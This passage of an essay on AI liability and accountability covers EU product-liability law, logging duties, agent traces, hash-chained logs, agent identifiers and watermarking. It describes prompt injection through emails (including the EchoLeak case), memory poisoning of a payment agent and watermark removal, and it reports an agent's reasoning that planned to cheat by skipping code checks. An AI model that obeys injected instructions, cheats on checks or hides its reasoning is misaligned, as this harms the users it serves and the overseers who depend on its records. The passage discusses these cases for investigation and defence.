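| The company must prove its innocence | $7 million | $6 million |

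If the company pays each claimant according to the probability that its agent harmed them, it can't profit by hiding harm, but it still saves $1 million by not logging. The 90 victims then receive too little, the other 40 claimants receive money they should not, and nobody learns how to repair the agent. A lawmaker who wants the records for safety reasons has to require them directly, or make companies without them pay more than the cost of the harm.

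### When nobody can estimate the probability

Sometimes there is no basis for a figure such as 67 percent. Porat and Stein (2000, in Hebrew) discuss *Hollis v. Dow Corning*, a 1995 decision of Canada's Supreme Court. One of Susan Hollis's silicone breast implants ruptured. The manufacturer had about 60 complaints of ruptures on record but had not warned her surgeon. The court accepted that Hollis would have refused the implants if she had known of the risk, but nobody could establish whether the surgeon would have passed a warning on. The court put the burden of proof on the manufacturer because its failure to warn had created the uncertainty, and Hollis won full damages.

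Porat and Stein think this was too much. Tens of thousands of women had implants that did not rupture, and Hollis might still have chosen implants after hearing of 60 complaints. They compare her position to owning a locked box that contains the answer. The box is worth her damages multiplied by the chance that its contents would support her. They would set that chance at 50 percent if nobody can estimate it.

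The 50 percent rule is reasonable when neither side could have known the answer. But if a company read its logs before deleting them, courts should make it prove it was not at fault or pay full damages. Under the 50 percent rule, a company that knew its logs proved its fault could halve the damages it owes by deleting them. The choice is harder when a company lost its logs through carelessness, and Porat and Stein warn that shifting the burden can overcompensate claimants and make defendants too cautious.

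### Is a new kind of claim necessary?

Critics have objected that courts already have enough tools. Depending on the facts, a judge can draw an inference, shift the burden of proof or penalise a party. A separate claim over missing evidence would add lawsuits and move attention from the original wrong to the record-keeping. To limit such claims, courts would probably have to require that the defendant knew what it was doing, which would exclude most of the careless losses that Porat and Stein want to cover.

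Israel Gilead, another law professor, also expected more litigation. He classed lost evidence as a purely economic loss, which courts are often reluctant to compensate. He added that, by Porat and Stein's own valuation method, each hunter should owe half the damages instead of all of them.

Porat and Stein answered that the loss is not purely economic, because it always accompanies a claim for some harm that the law already recognises. They did not expect many more lawsuits, since badly injured people usually sue anyway if they sense that someone did wrong, and a clear rule would help the parties settle. They accepted that either result was defensible in the case of the hunters.

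Their answer on litigation is convincing when the person who lost the evidence is already a defendant, but then shifting the burden of proof does much the same without a separate claim. Porat and Stein count a shifted burden as one form of the liability they propose, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A separate claim is most useful against outsiders, such as a hosting company that deletes another firm's logs.

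### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Victims of AI systems in Europe will soon have some of these remedies. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It covers software, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

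The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused that damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in a form people can understand. According to the preamble, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the information it has.

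Article 10 lets the court presume what she cannot prove. It must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

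If the product is defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The European Union's example of such complexity is a claim that would require her to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut every presumption.

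The new rules apply to products that companies first sell or put into service after December 8, 2026, and the old law still covers earlier ones. Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law by December 9. With just under four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Austria still had no government bill on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

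National laws may also differ in how much they help claimants. Covington (2025) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents from existing information. Finland's draft does not, and it rules out fines for companies that refuse to disclose evidence. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden describe the "excessive difficulties" test in less demanding terms, which could make it easier to use.

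### An invented claim

Suppose that in 2027 Ana buys an insulin pump controlled by an AI program. One night the pump delivers far too much insulin, and she suffers brain damage. The pump's display shows how much it delivered but not why. The program may have triggered the dose, or Ana may have pressed the manual button while half asleep.

She sues the manufacturer and shows the court her hospital tests, a photograph of the display and two complaints from other users. That makes her claim plausible. She asks for the pump's log from that night, every complaint about overdoses, and all the data the company used to train the program. The judge orders the company to hand over the log and the complaints, with an explanation a doctor could follow, but refuses to order it to hand over the training data because that would be disproportionate.

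If the log shows the program ordered the dose for no reason, Ana has proved a defect. Her injury is typical of an insulin overdose, so the court presumes the defect caused it. If the log shows she pressed the button, the company will probably win, although she could argue that a safe pump would have refused such a dose or asked her to confirm it.

If the company has the log but refuses to hand it over, the court must presume that the pump was defective. Under Article 10, the refusal alone does not create a presumption that the defect caused Ana's injury, but the nature of the injury does. The company may try to rebut both presumptions, though its best evidence would be the log it is withholding.

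If the pump never made a log, the company has nothing to disclose, so on the wording of Article 9 it has not failed to disclose anything. Ana's position then depends on whether some law required the log. According to the preamble, courts should presume a defect when a product lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. The logging duties in the EU's AI Act could therefore decide a case like hers.

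If no law required a log, Ana has to rely on the rule for excessive difficulties. She must persuade the judge that proof is too hard to get and that a defect is likely. The two complaints may be enough if both users had received the same software update. If she has only her own word that she didn't press the button, she may well lose.

The Directive's articles on evidence do not address a log that the company made and then deleted before Ana sued. A deleted log is arguably no longer at the company's disposal, and the Directive lets national law set the penalties for failing to disclose evidence. The judge would have to apply national rules on destroyed evidence.

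The Directive is therefore hardest on a company that keeps good records and hides them. A company that makes no records can face an easier test, unless a law requires it to make them. Without such a law, a cautious lawyer might advise a manufacturer to record less.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used professionally. A company cannot claim under it if an AI agent deletes its customer database, and a person cannot claim if her only complaint is that an AI system discriminated against her or cost her money. These claimants have to use other laws, which often require proof of fault.

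The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025, was meant to help with claims based on fault. A Council of the EU text describes it as a set of common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof.

Recent incidents with AI agents have revived the argument over AI liability. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European law. But *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Parliament is divided. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

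The Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers, and it will cover an AI system that injures someone in a similar way. The case of the company whose database was deleted is a better argument for a new law. If the agent was not defective but the firm using it gave it permissions it should never have had, that firm is at fault, and it also holds the logs. The victim needs a right to see the logs, and a presumption in the victim's favour if the firm won't produce them.

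## Recording what an AI system did

A court can make a company hand over a log only if the company made one and still has it. Airliners have carried voice recorders since 1966, yet American investigators still lack evidence when nobody made a record or a recorder erased it too soon. Both problems occurred in one accident in January 2024.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 at about 14,800 feet, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an unused doorway. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts had been missing since the plane left the factory. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*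 (2025), the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came loose.

Boeing workers had opened the door plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets beside it. Company rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and called for an inspection, but nobody created one. Someone closed the plug on September 19, when no member of the door team was on duty, and insulation soon hid the empty bolt holes. The inspector who signed off the area checked only the jobs on record, such as the rivets.

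No one told the investigators they knew who had opened or closed the plug. The NTSB therefore couldn't determine whether those workers had enough training to understand why the record mattered. It could still explain the accident, partly because a Boeing photograph showed the closed plug without its hardware. It blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. Boeing's instruction on removal records was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than requirements, and the company had revised it 11 times in ten years. People are likely to skip a record with instructions like these when a job is unusual, which is when investigators will most need it. AI developers can avoid this problem by having software write the log.

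The voice recorder kept only the last two hours. The airline's manual told pilots to cut its power after an accident, but nobody did so before the recording was overwritten. "There was nothing on the cockpit voice recorder," the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The recording would probably have added little about the bolts. But without it, the NTSB could not tell whether noise alone had repeatedly kept the captain and a flight attendant from reaching each other over the interphone. Knowing this would have helped it choose between new equipment, new procedures and more training.

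In a near miss in San Francisco in 2017, an Air Canada crew lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had erased the crew's conversation. The NTSB responded in October 2018 by recommending recorders that hold 25 hours, and it counts more than 20 investigations since then that suffered because a recorder had overwritten its data. A recorder therefore has to keep its data for as long as people take to notice a problem, which may be much longer than the event.

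The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the 25-hour rule for new aircraft in February 2026. It covers airliners built since May 16, 2025, and will extend to smaller aircraft in 2027 and 2029. Congress has also ordered airlines to refit existing airliners by May 16, 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. That deadline is more than eleven years after the NTSB's recommendation. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) estimates that the longer recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft. Refitting an old one requires buying a whole recorder, which costs about $25,000 or more.

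### What a trace should hold

A trace is the time-ordered record of an AI system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and permissions during a task. A tool call is a request to other software, for example to search the web or make a payment.

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and one morning the agent pays $4,000 to a stranger. An employee may have asked for the payment. A fraudster may have hidden instructions in an email that the agent processed, an attack called prompt injection. The accounting software may have returned the wrong account number, or the developer may have changed the model overnight. The firm's bank statement would look the same in every case, so no one could use it to tell which of these happened.

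Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out which records would help. They looked for causes in how developers had built the system, in the conditions in which it ran, and in the agent's own errors, such as overlooking an instruction. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to make a similar list for attacks on agents. The main items from both lists are:

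| Item in the trace | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model and software version | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour, and who else uses the same version |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | Whether the developer's own instructions led to the action |
| User's input | What the employee asked for |
| Retrieved content, such as emails and web pages, with its source | Whether an outsider planted instructions or false information |
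| Reads from and writes to the agent's memory | Whether an earlier task affected this one |
| Reasoning text | What plans and assumptions the model wrote out before acting |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What the agent did, and whether a tool failed |
| Permissions, and the account that the agent used | Whether narrower access would have prevented the harm |
| Human approvals | Whether a person agreed to the action |
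| Sampling settings | Whether a rerun used the same settings as the original |
| Timestamps | In what order things happened |

Sampling settings matter because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The temperature setting controls how much the choices vary, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. An investigator who reruns the task with other settings may get a harmless result and wrongly conclude that the agent worked properly. The rerun also needs the original tool results, because a web page the agent read may have changed since the incident.

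Reasoning text can help investigators understand what an agent did. Ezell and colleagues report that in one OpenAI test, an agent's reasoning text contained a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. But reasoning text doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action, and training that penalises a model for writing about cheating can lead it to cheat without mentioning it. If the reasoning text and the tool calls conflict about what the agent did, investigators should trust the tool calls.

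An approval proves little unless the trace includes what the approver saw. A manager who clicked "approve" under the words "office supplies, $400" did not agree to pay $4,000 to a stranger, but a trace that records only the click would not show the difference. Similarly, an agent that operates a web browser may log only the coordinates of its click, when an investigator needs to know that the button there was labelled "Approve".

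In 2025 researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices left out the details that would explain why the attack worked, so Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, and to judge whether the fix was adequate, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

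### An incident as a trajectory

An investigator can often describe the failure of a simple AI system with one input and one bad output. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that an incident involving an agent should be described as a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of steps that led to the harm.

Suppose the paying agent keeps notes between tasks. In January it processes an email from a fraudster who claims that a supplier has changed banks, and it saves the new account number. In September the supplier sends a real invoice, a manager approves the right amount, and the agent pays it into the fraudster's account. Nothing in September's trace looks wrong except the account number. To learn where the number came from, an investigator needs the January entry that records the change to the agent's memory and the email that prompted it.

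Every component can work as its designers intended and still contribute to the harm. Suppose one agent summarises emails and passes the summaries to a second, which makes payments. The first correctly includes a fraudster's request in its summary, and the second has instructions to act on whatever the first sends. Testing each agent alone would reveal no fault, so the trace has to include the messages between them and how much trust the designers gave each source.

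Pustozerova and colleagues would also record what the agent was allowed to do, as well as what it did. If it could use 40 tools but used only three, the firm probably gave it too much access, even if the extra access played no part in this incident. The record should also show how much autonomy the firm intended the agent to have and how much it had in practice. For example, a firm may have designed its agent to ask before every payment, and an employee may later have turned that requirement off.

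Timestamps alone may not establish the order of events, because different computers' clocks differ. If one clock is two seconds slow, an approval given after a payment can appear to come before it. Numbering the log entries and noting which earlier entry each one responds to avoids this.

### Making changes to the log visible

After an incident, someone may want to alter the log. A company can make such changes detectable with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a small change to the data should give a different one. The method has four steps:

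1. The logging software writes an entry.
2. It calculates a hash from the new entry together with the hash of the previous entry.
3. It stores the result beside the new entry.
4. To check the log later, an auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

A toy version starts with a hash of 7. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number of dollars in the entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new hash.

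| Entry | Event | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An invoice for $400 arrives | 31 × 7 + 400 = 617 | 617 |
| 2 | A manager approves $400 | 31 × 617 + 400 = 19,527 | 584 |
| 3 | The agent pays $4,000 | 31 × 584 + 4,000 = 22,104 | 170 |

Suppose someone at the firm changes the second entry to show that the manager approved $4,000. The auditor recalculates its hash and gets 196 instead of 584. If the forger has also replaced 584 with 196, the auditor finds a mismatch at the third entry, whose hash should now be 106 but is recorded as 170. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later hash as well.

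A forger with full access to the log can do that, and the new chain will be consistent. The firm can guard against this by regularly sending its latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or insurer. If the outsider holds 170 and the log now ends in 106, someone has rewritten it. The outsider learns nothing about the firm's payments. The forger can still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent undetected, so sending a hash every minute protects the firm better than sending one every week.

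A false entry can easily match the toy hash. Changing the approval from $400 to $1,397 leaves its hash at 584, because the amounts differ by 997. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which uses every character of an entry and has so many possible values that finding a false entry with the right hash should be impractical.

A chain of hashes can show that somebody changed an entry, but not whether the original entry was true or complete. The operator of an AI system must also keep the record where the system cannot alter it.

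### What to report and what to keep

An incident report can omit some of the trace. Ezell and colleagues propose that it identify the exact model version and the tools, and include the sampling settings and a redacted log. The developer and the firm using the agent would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component and show them to investigators on request. They would also keep a history of changes to the model and its surrounding software, and a record of each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before and after the agent used it.

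For most text-based agents, storage is a weak excuse for not keeping traces. If a service handles a million runs a day and each trace takes up 200 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novel, then the total is

1,000,000 × 200 kB = 200 GB a day

200 GB × 183 days = about 37 TB over six months

At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing 37 TB would cost about $740 a month. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage. If each trace took up 20 megabytes, the cost would be about $73,000 a month. The company can save space by storing only one copy of anything that many runs share, such as the system prompt.

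In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend keeping everything for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins. They would also allow a longer period from the start for riskier work, such as financial decisions, purchases through a user's account or anything involving weapons. In the example, keeping 1 percent of the traces for two years instead of six months would add only about 1.1 TB.

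Choosing the right 1 percent is difficult. A company that relies on automatic warnings will miss the incidents that only a person notices. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. That study covered faults in the services, not harm to the public, but harm outside the company is probably even harder to detect automatically. The default period should therefore be long enough for victims to discover what happened and complain. A complaint should also stop deletion automatically, so that saving the evidence doesn't depend on someone remembering to do it, as it did on the Alaska Airlines flight.

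### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logging must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change this period (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). According to the appliedAI Institute, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. An investigator may need logs from both, because the provider may hold the model's outputs while the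 deployer holds the records of what its own software did with them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. This law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before the deadline, on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new dates, as given by Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, are:

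- December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.
- August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

For machinery, the European Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 19, to the separate regulation that already covers it, as the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains.

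The delay would matter to Ana, whose pump gave her an insulin overdose in 2027 in the earlier example. If the pump kept no log, the AI Act's logging duty would start too late for a court to presume a defect on that ground, even if the pump counts as high-risk. She would have to find another law that required a log.

The rules will still leave gaps once they apply. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the three articles don't specify any fields for tool calls, memory or delegation between agents. A provider might therefore argue that a list of times and error codes is enough, though such a list wouldn't help explain the $4,000 payment. They also warn that keeping logs for six months may not be enough when an attacker plants false information gradually. In the example of the changed bank account, the January entry could lawfully have been deleted by September. An agent that only pays a firm's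 suppliers may not count as high-risk, in which case these articles don't require any log.

A technical standard could fix the first gap by listing what a trace must contain for any agent that can spend money, change data or send messages. Legislators would have to fix the other two. A year would be a better minimum for keeping such agents' traces, because victims often need months to discover the harm and find a lawyer.

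### Privacy

The strongest objection to this logging is that traces contain people's private information. Users ask AI systems about illnesses, debts and marriages, and an agent with access to someone's email may copy messages from people who never agreed to use it. European data protection law bars companies from collecting or keeping more personal data than they need. Sidhu and colleagues want traces complete enough for an outsider to verify what happened, but acknowledge that keeping less personal data can make this impossible.

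Replacing names with codes does not reliably hide people's identities. A trace that identifies someone only as "user 5518" may still include her job, town and illness, and researchers have repeatedly identified people from supposedly anonymous data.

A large store of traces is also worth stealing. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens, the digital keys an agent uses to enter other systems, among the things to document. A thief who found a working token in the log could enter the same systems, so a company should record only a hash of each token, which is enough to identify the one the agent used.

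Pilots raised similar objections to the 25-hour recorder. Thirty-seven commenters told the FAA they were worried about privacy. Some feared that employers would punish pilots for remarks on earlier, unrelated flights, and that crews would start censoring themselves, which could itself cause accidents. The FAA answered that its rules already forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but said it has no control over what airlines do with recordings they own. This didn't resolve the worries many of the pilots had about their employers. Employees who work with AI agents have the same reason to worry, since a firm could search the traces to find out who works slowly or complains about the boss. A law that requires traces should therefore restrict how both employers and regulators may use them.

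Keeping some records longer than others is one way to reduce the loss of privacy. A company could keep times, software versions, tool names and permissions for several years, since these usually reveal much less than the text of a conversation. It could delete the text after the default period unless someone had reported an incident or the task was risky.

The company can delete a text without breaking the chain of hashes if it hashes each text separately, builds the chain from those hashes, and keeps the hash of the deleted text. An auditor can then still check the rest of the log. Someone might guess a short deleted text by hashing likely candidates until one matches, so the software should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

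Sealed access protects the text while the company still has it. The company encrypts each trace, and an independent body holds the keys. To get the key to a trace, an investigator has to name the incident and give a reason. The independent body records every request, so that people can find out if someone has read their data and complain. This would stop a curious manager from browsing, but not a dishonest employee at the independent body. It would also slow down engineers who need traces to fix ordinary faults, so a company could let them read each trace for a week before sealing it.

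Sealing also helps with a risk described by Pustozerova and colleagues, that an attacker might cause an incident at a rival company to force it to publish a report containing its secrets. If investigators can see the full trace but the public report contains only broad categories, the attacker gains much less. The categories must be broad enough to cover many incidents, because a report about the only hospital in a region that uses a certain agent would identify the hospital even without naming it.

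Some customers want no logs. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved customers agreements under which they store no inputs or outputs by default, unless a law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that this limits later investigations, and suggest being strict about who qualifies. It would be better to require customers to keep the trace themselves. A hospital or law firm has good reasons not to leave its clients' secrets with an AI developer, but those reasons don't justify having no record of what the agent did.

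## Linking an AI action to its model, operator and user

A trace helps only if the investigator knows which company to ask for it. Suppose Marie gets an email that seems to come from her grandson, with a photograph showing him in a hospital bed. She sends €3,000 for his treatment, then learns that he is fine. The police have the email, the photograph and the number of an emptied bank account. They suspect that an AI agent wrote to her. They need to know whose model produced the text and the picture, who ran it, and who gave it instructions.

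Ordinary internet records can only partly link an AI action to its model, operator and user. An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, can change, and several people can share one. An email service records which account sent a message, but someone can open an account under a false name. An authentication token identifies a customer of one online service but doesn't help other services recognise the same agent.

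### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system (roughly, a single chat session) an identifier, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. It is accompanied by information such as the system's past incidents and the identifiers of any instances that created this one.

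In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, and each sub-agent gives its identifier to the telephone service, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police look up the calls, obtain a warrant for the companies' logs, and follow the identifiers back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to trace the calls through IP addresses anyway, in which case the identifiers would only save time. Saving time matters a great deal, though, if the companies delete their logs after 30 days.

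An identifier is worthless if swindlers can fake it. Ordinary encryption of internet traffic stops them from altering one on its way to the telephone service. They could also invent one and claim that a reputable company issued it, which a digital signature prevents. The company creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It uses the secret key to calculate a code from the identifier, and anyone can use the public key to check that the code came from the holder of the secret key.

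The swindler could still copy a genuine signed identifier from an honest agent's email into his own email. To stop him, the company has to sign the identifier together with its message. The copied signature then fails the check because his message is different.

Even a valid signature proves only that the company made the statement, which may be false. The firm TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were less trustworthy than websites without one.

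Several organisations have since started building these systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID among the services that manage agents' identities and access. It also lists A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A in March 2026. But *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covered the full life of a delegation, in which a person gives an agent authority and the agent may pass some of it on.

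An identifier can lead to a user's account without showing what the user asked for. Suppose a customer signs a statement that her agent may spend up to €500 on train tickets until Friday. If the agent hands the task to another agent, it adds a signed statement with the same or narrower limits. Someone investigating a payment of €3,000 could then see which agent had exceeded its authority. Without such statements, the investigator has to reconstruct the instructions from each company's traces.

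### Signed metadata on files

C2PA is the main standard for signing metadata, the information a file carries alongside its contents. Camera makers and photo-editing software also use it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its model Claude attaches a signed C2PA note to image files it generates. The signature covers a hash of the picture, so if someone changes the picture without signing it again, it no longer matches the signed hash.

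If Marie's photograph had such a note, the police would know which company to approach. Anthropic leaves out information that identifies the user, so the police would have to ask the company to find the picture in its logs.

Taking a screenshot or saving the picture in another format can also remove the note, so a missing note is almost no evidence that a picture wasn't made by AI. Suppose 90 percent of AI pictures have lost their notes by the time the police see them, and 99 percent of ordinary photographs have no note saying that AI made them. A missing note is then only 1.1 times as likely for an ordinary photograph as for an AI picture.

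### Watermarks in text

An email's text can't carry a signed note, so AI companies put a statistical pattern into the words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally chooses at random between good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the previous few words determine the choice. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and count how often the text matches it.

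In a simplified text watermark, every choice is between two equally good words, and a key determines which one the model uses. Text from any other source agrees with the key about half the time, so the chance of 20 agreements out of 20 is about one in a million. If someone's edits disturb 60 percent of the choices, those agree half the time by luck and the rest always agree, so about 70 percent agree overall. In a passage with 20 choices, that means 14 agreements, which unmarked text would reach or exceed about 6 percent of the time. In a passage with 200 choices, it means 140, which unmarked text would reach or exceed less than once in ten million times, so a longer passage can still be identified after the same proportion of edits.

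The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in computer code or statements of fact. On some older Claude models, it may be unreliable if the customer changes the sampling settings.

A watermark match shows that Claude probably had a part in the text, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that if press officers use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases, the releases could end up with an AI mark. The warning is right for translation, since Claude chooses every word. Proofreading is less of a worry, because Claude changes so few words that the detector may find nothing.

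Neither of Anthropic's articles gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, and investigators need both. Suppose the police test 10,000 emails, and a certain model wrote 100 of them. The detector flags 90 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, or 1 percent. More than half of the flagged emails are false alarms. If the false-positive rate were one in 10,000, about 99 percent of the flags would be right. A court should not rely on a watermark until the company discloses these rates for texts of similar length.

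### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires such marks. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that the grace period for older systems ended on December 2. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

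The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the Commission. Signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and a watermark. The standards body IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for the metadata. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. The threshold is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, so a scam message can easily be short enough to go unmarked.

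Each signatory must also offer a free detector, though it may restrict the one for plain text to verified experts such as police, journalists and researchers. It must provide the result on request as a signed file with the time and a hash of the content, which would help prove in court what the police tested. If a company closes and nobody replaces its detector, it must give the detector to the authorities so that old evidence can still be tested.

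But each company has its own key, so the police may have to try many detectors. If they run Marie's email through 40 of them, and each wrongly flags 1 percent of texts, the chance of at least one false match is 33 percent. A match from such a search should therefore raise less suspicion than a match for a company the police already had a reason to test. Detectors are also hard to compare because, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), no common benchmarks exist yet and companies will at first rely on their own tests.

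The duty is meant to show people that AI made something, and it does much less to identify who used the AI. The Code merely encourages signatories to record the system's name, the company's name and the time, and leaves the model's version optional. It creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A company could therefore comply fully and still be unable to tell the police who had asked its AI for the hospital photograph. Legislators could fix this by requiring each file's metadata to include a random reference number that only the company could match to an entry in its logs.

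### Copies and descendants of a model

If the police seize a computer with an AI model on it, they can identify the model from its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by comparing a hash of the file with hashes that developers have published. A match shows that the file is an exact copy of the developer's, but not that this model wrote to Marie, since the computer may hold several models and its owner may have used none of them to write to her.

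Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the hash no longer matches the original model's. Compressing the model by storing its weights with fewer digits has the same effect.

If someone keeps a record of which model came from which, investigators can trace a fine-tuned model to its parent. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company that fine-tunes models for its customers should give each new system its own identifier, with a link to the parent's. If the parent turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the company can find and warn everyone who uses a descendant. But a person who downloads a model can fine-tune it and record nothing. An investigator who has both models' weights can compare them, because light fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. Someone who has only the model's output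 has much weaker evidence, because developers can train one model to imitate another's answers.

### Models that people run themselves

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest to trace. The watermark depends on how the software chooses among words, so a person who runs the model on his own computer can remove the watermark by switching to ordinary random numbers. He can also leave out the metadata, and no company has a log of what he did.

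Under the Code, open-source developers need only advise users in their documentation against deliberately removing metadata marks, whereas other signatories must prohibit it. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, had listed open-weight models among the areas where an earlier draft needed strengthening. Stricter terms would do more to reassure the public than to hinder fraudsters, who are already willing to break the law.

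The services that agents need are a better place to require identifiers. A swindler can run a model privately, but he still needs an email service to reach Marie and a bank to collect her money. Chan and colleagues suggest that such services ask an agent for an identifier when it makes a large payment or contacts people, and limit how much agents without one can do. An email service might let an unidentified agent write to only 20 new people a day. Marie could still be among the 20, but the swindler could no longer write to 10,000 people in an afternoon. Honest people who run their own agents would need a cheap way to get an identifier. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of security certificates to websites.

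### When one record is missing

Suppose that Marie's swindler used a commercial agent, and that five organisations each hold one link between her email and his name:

1. The email service knows which server sent the message.
2. The hosting company knows which AI company rented the server.
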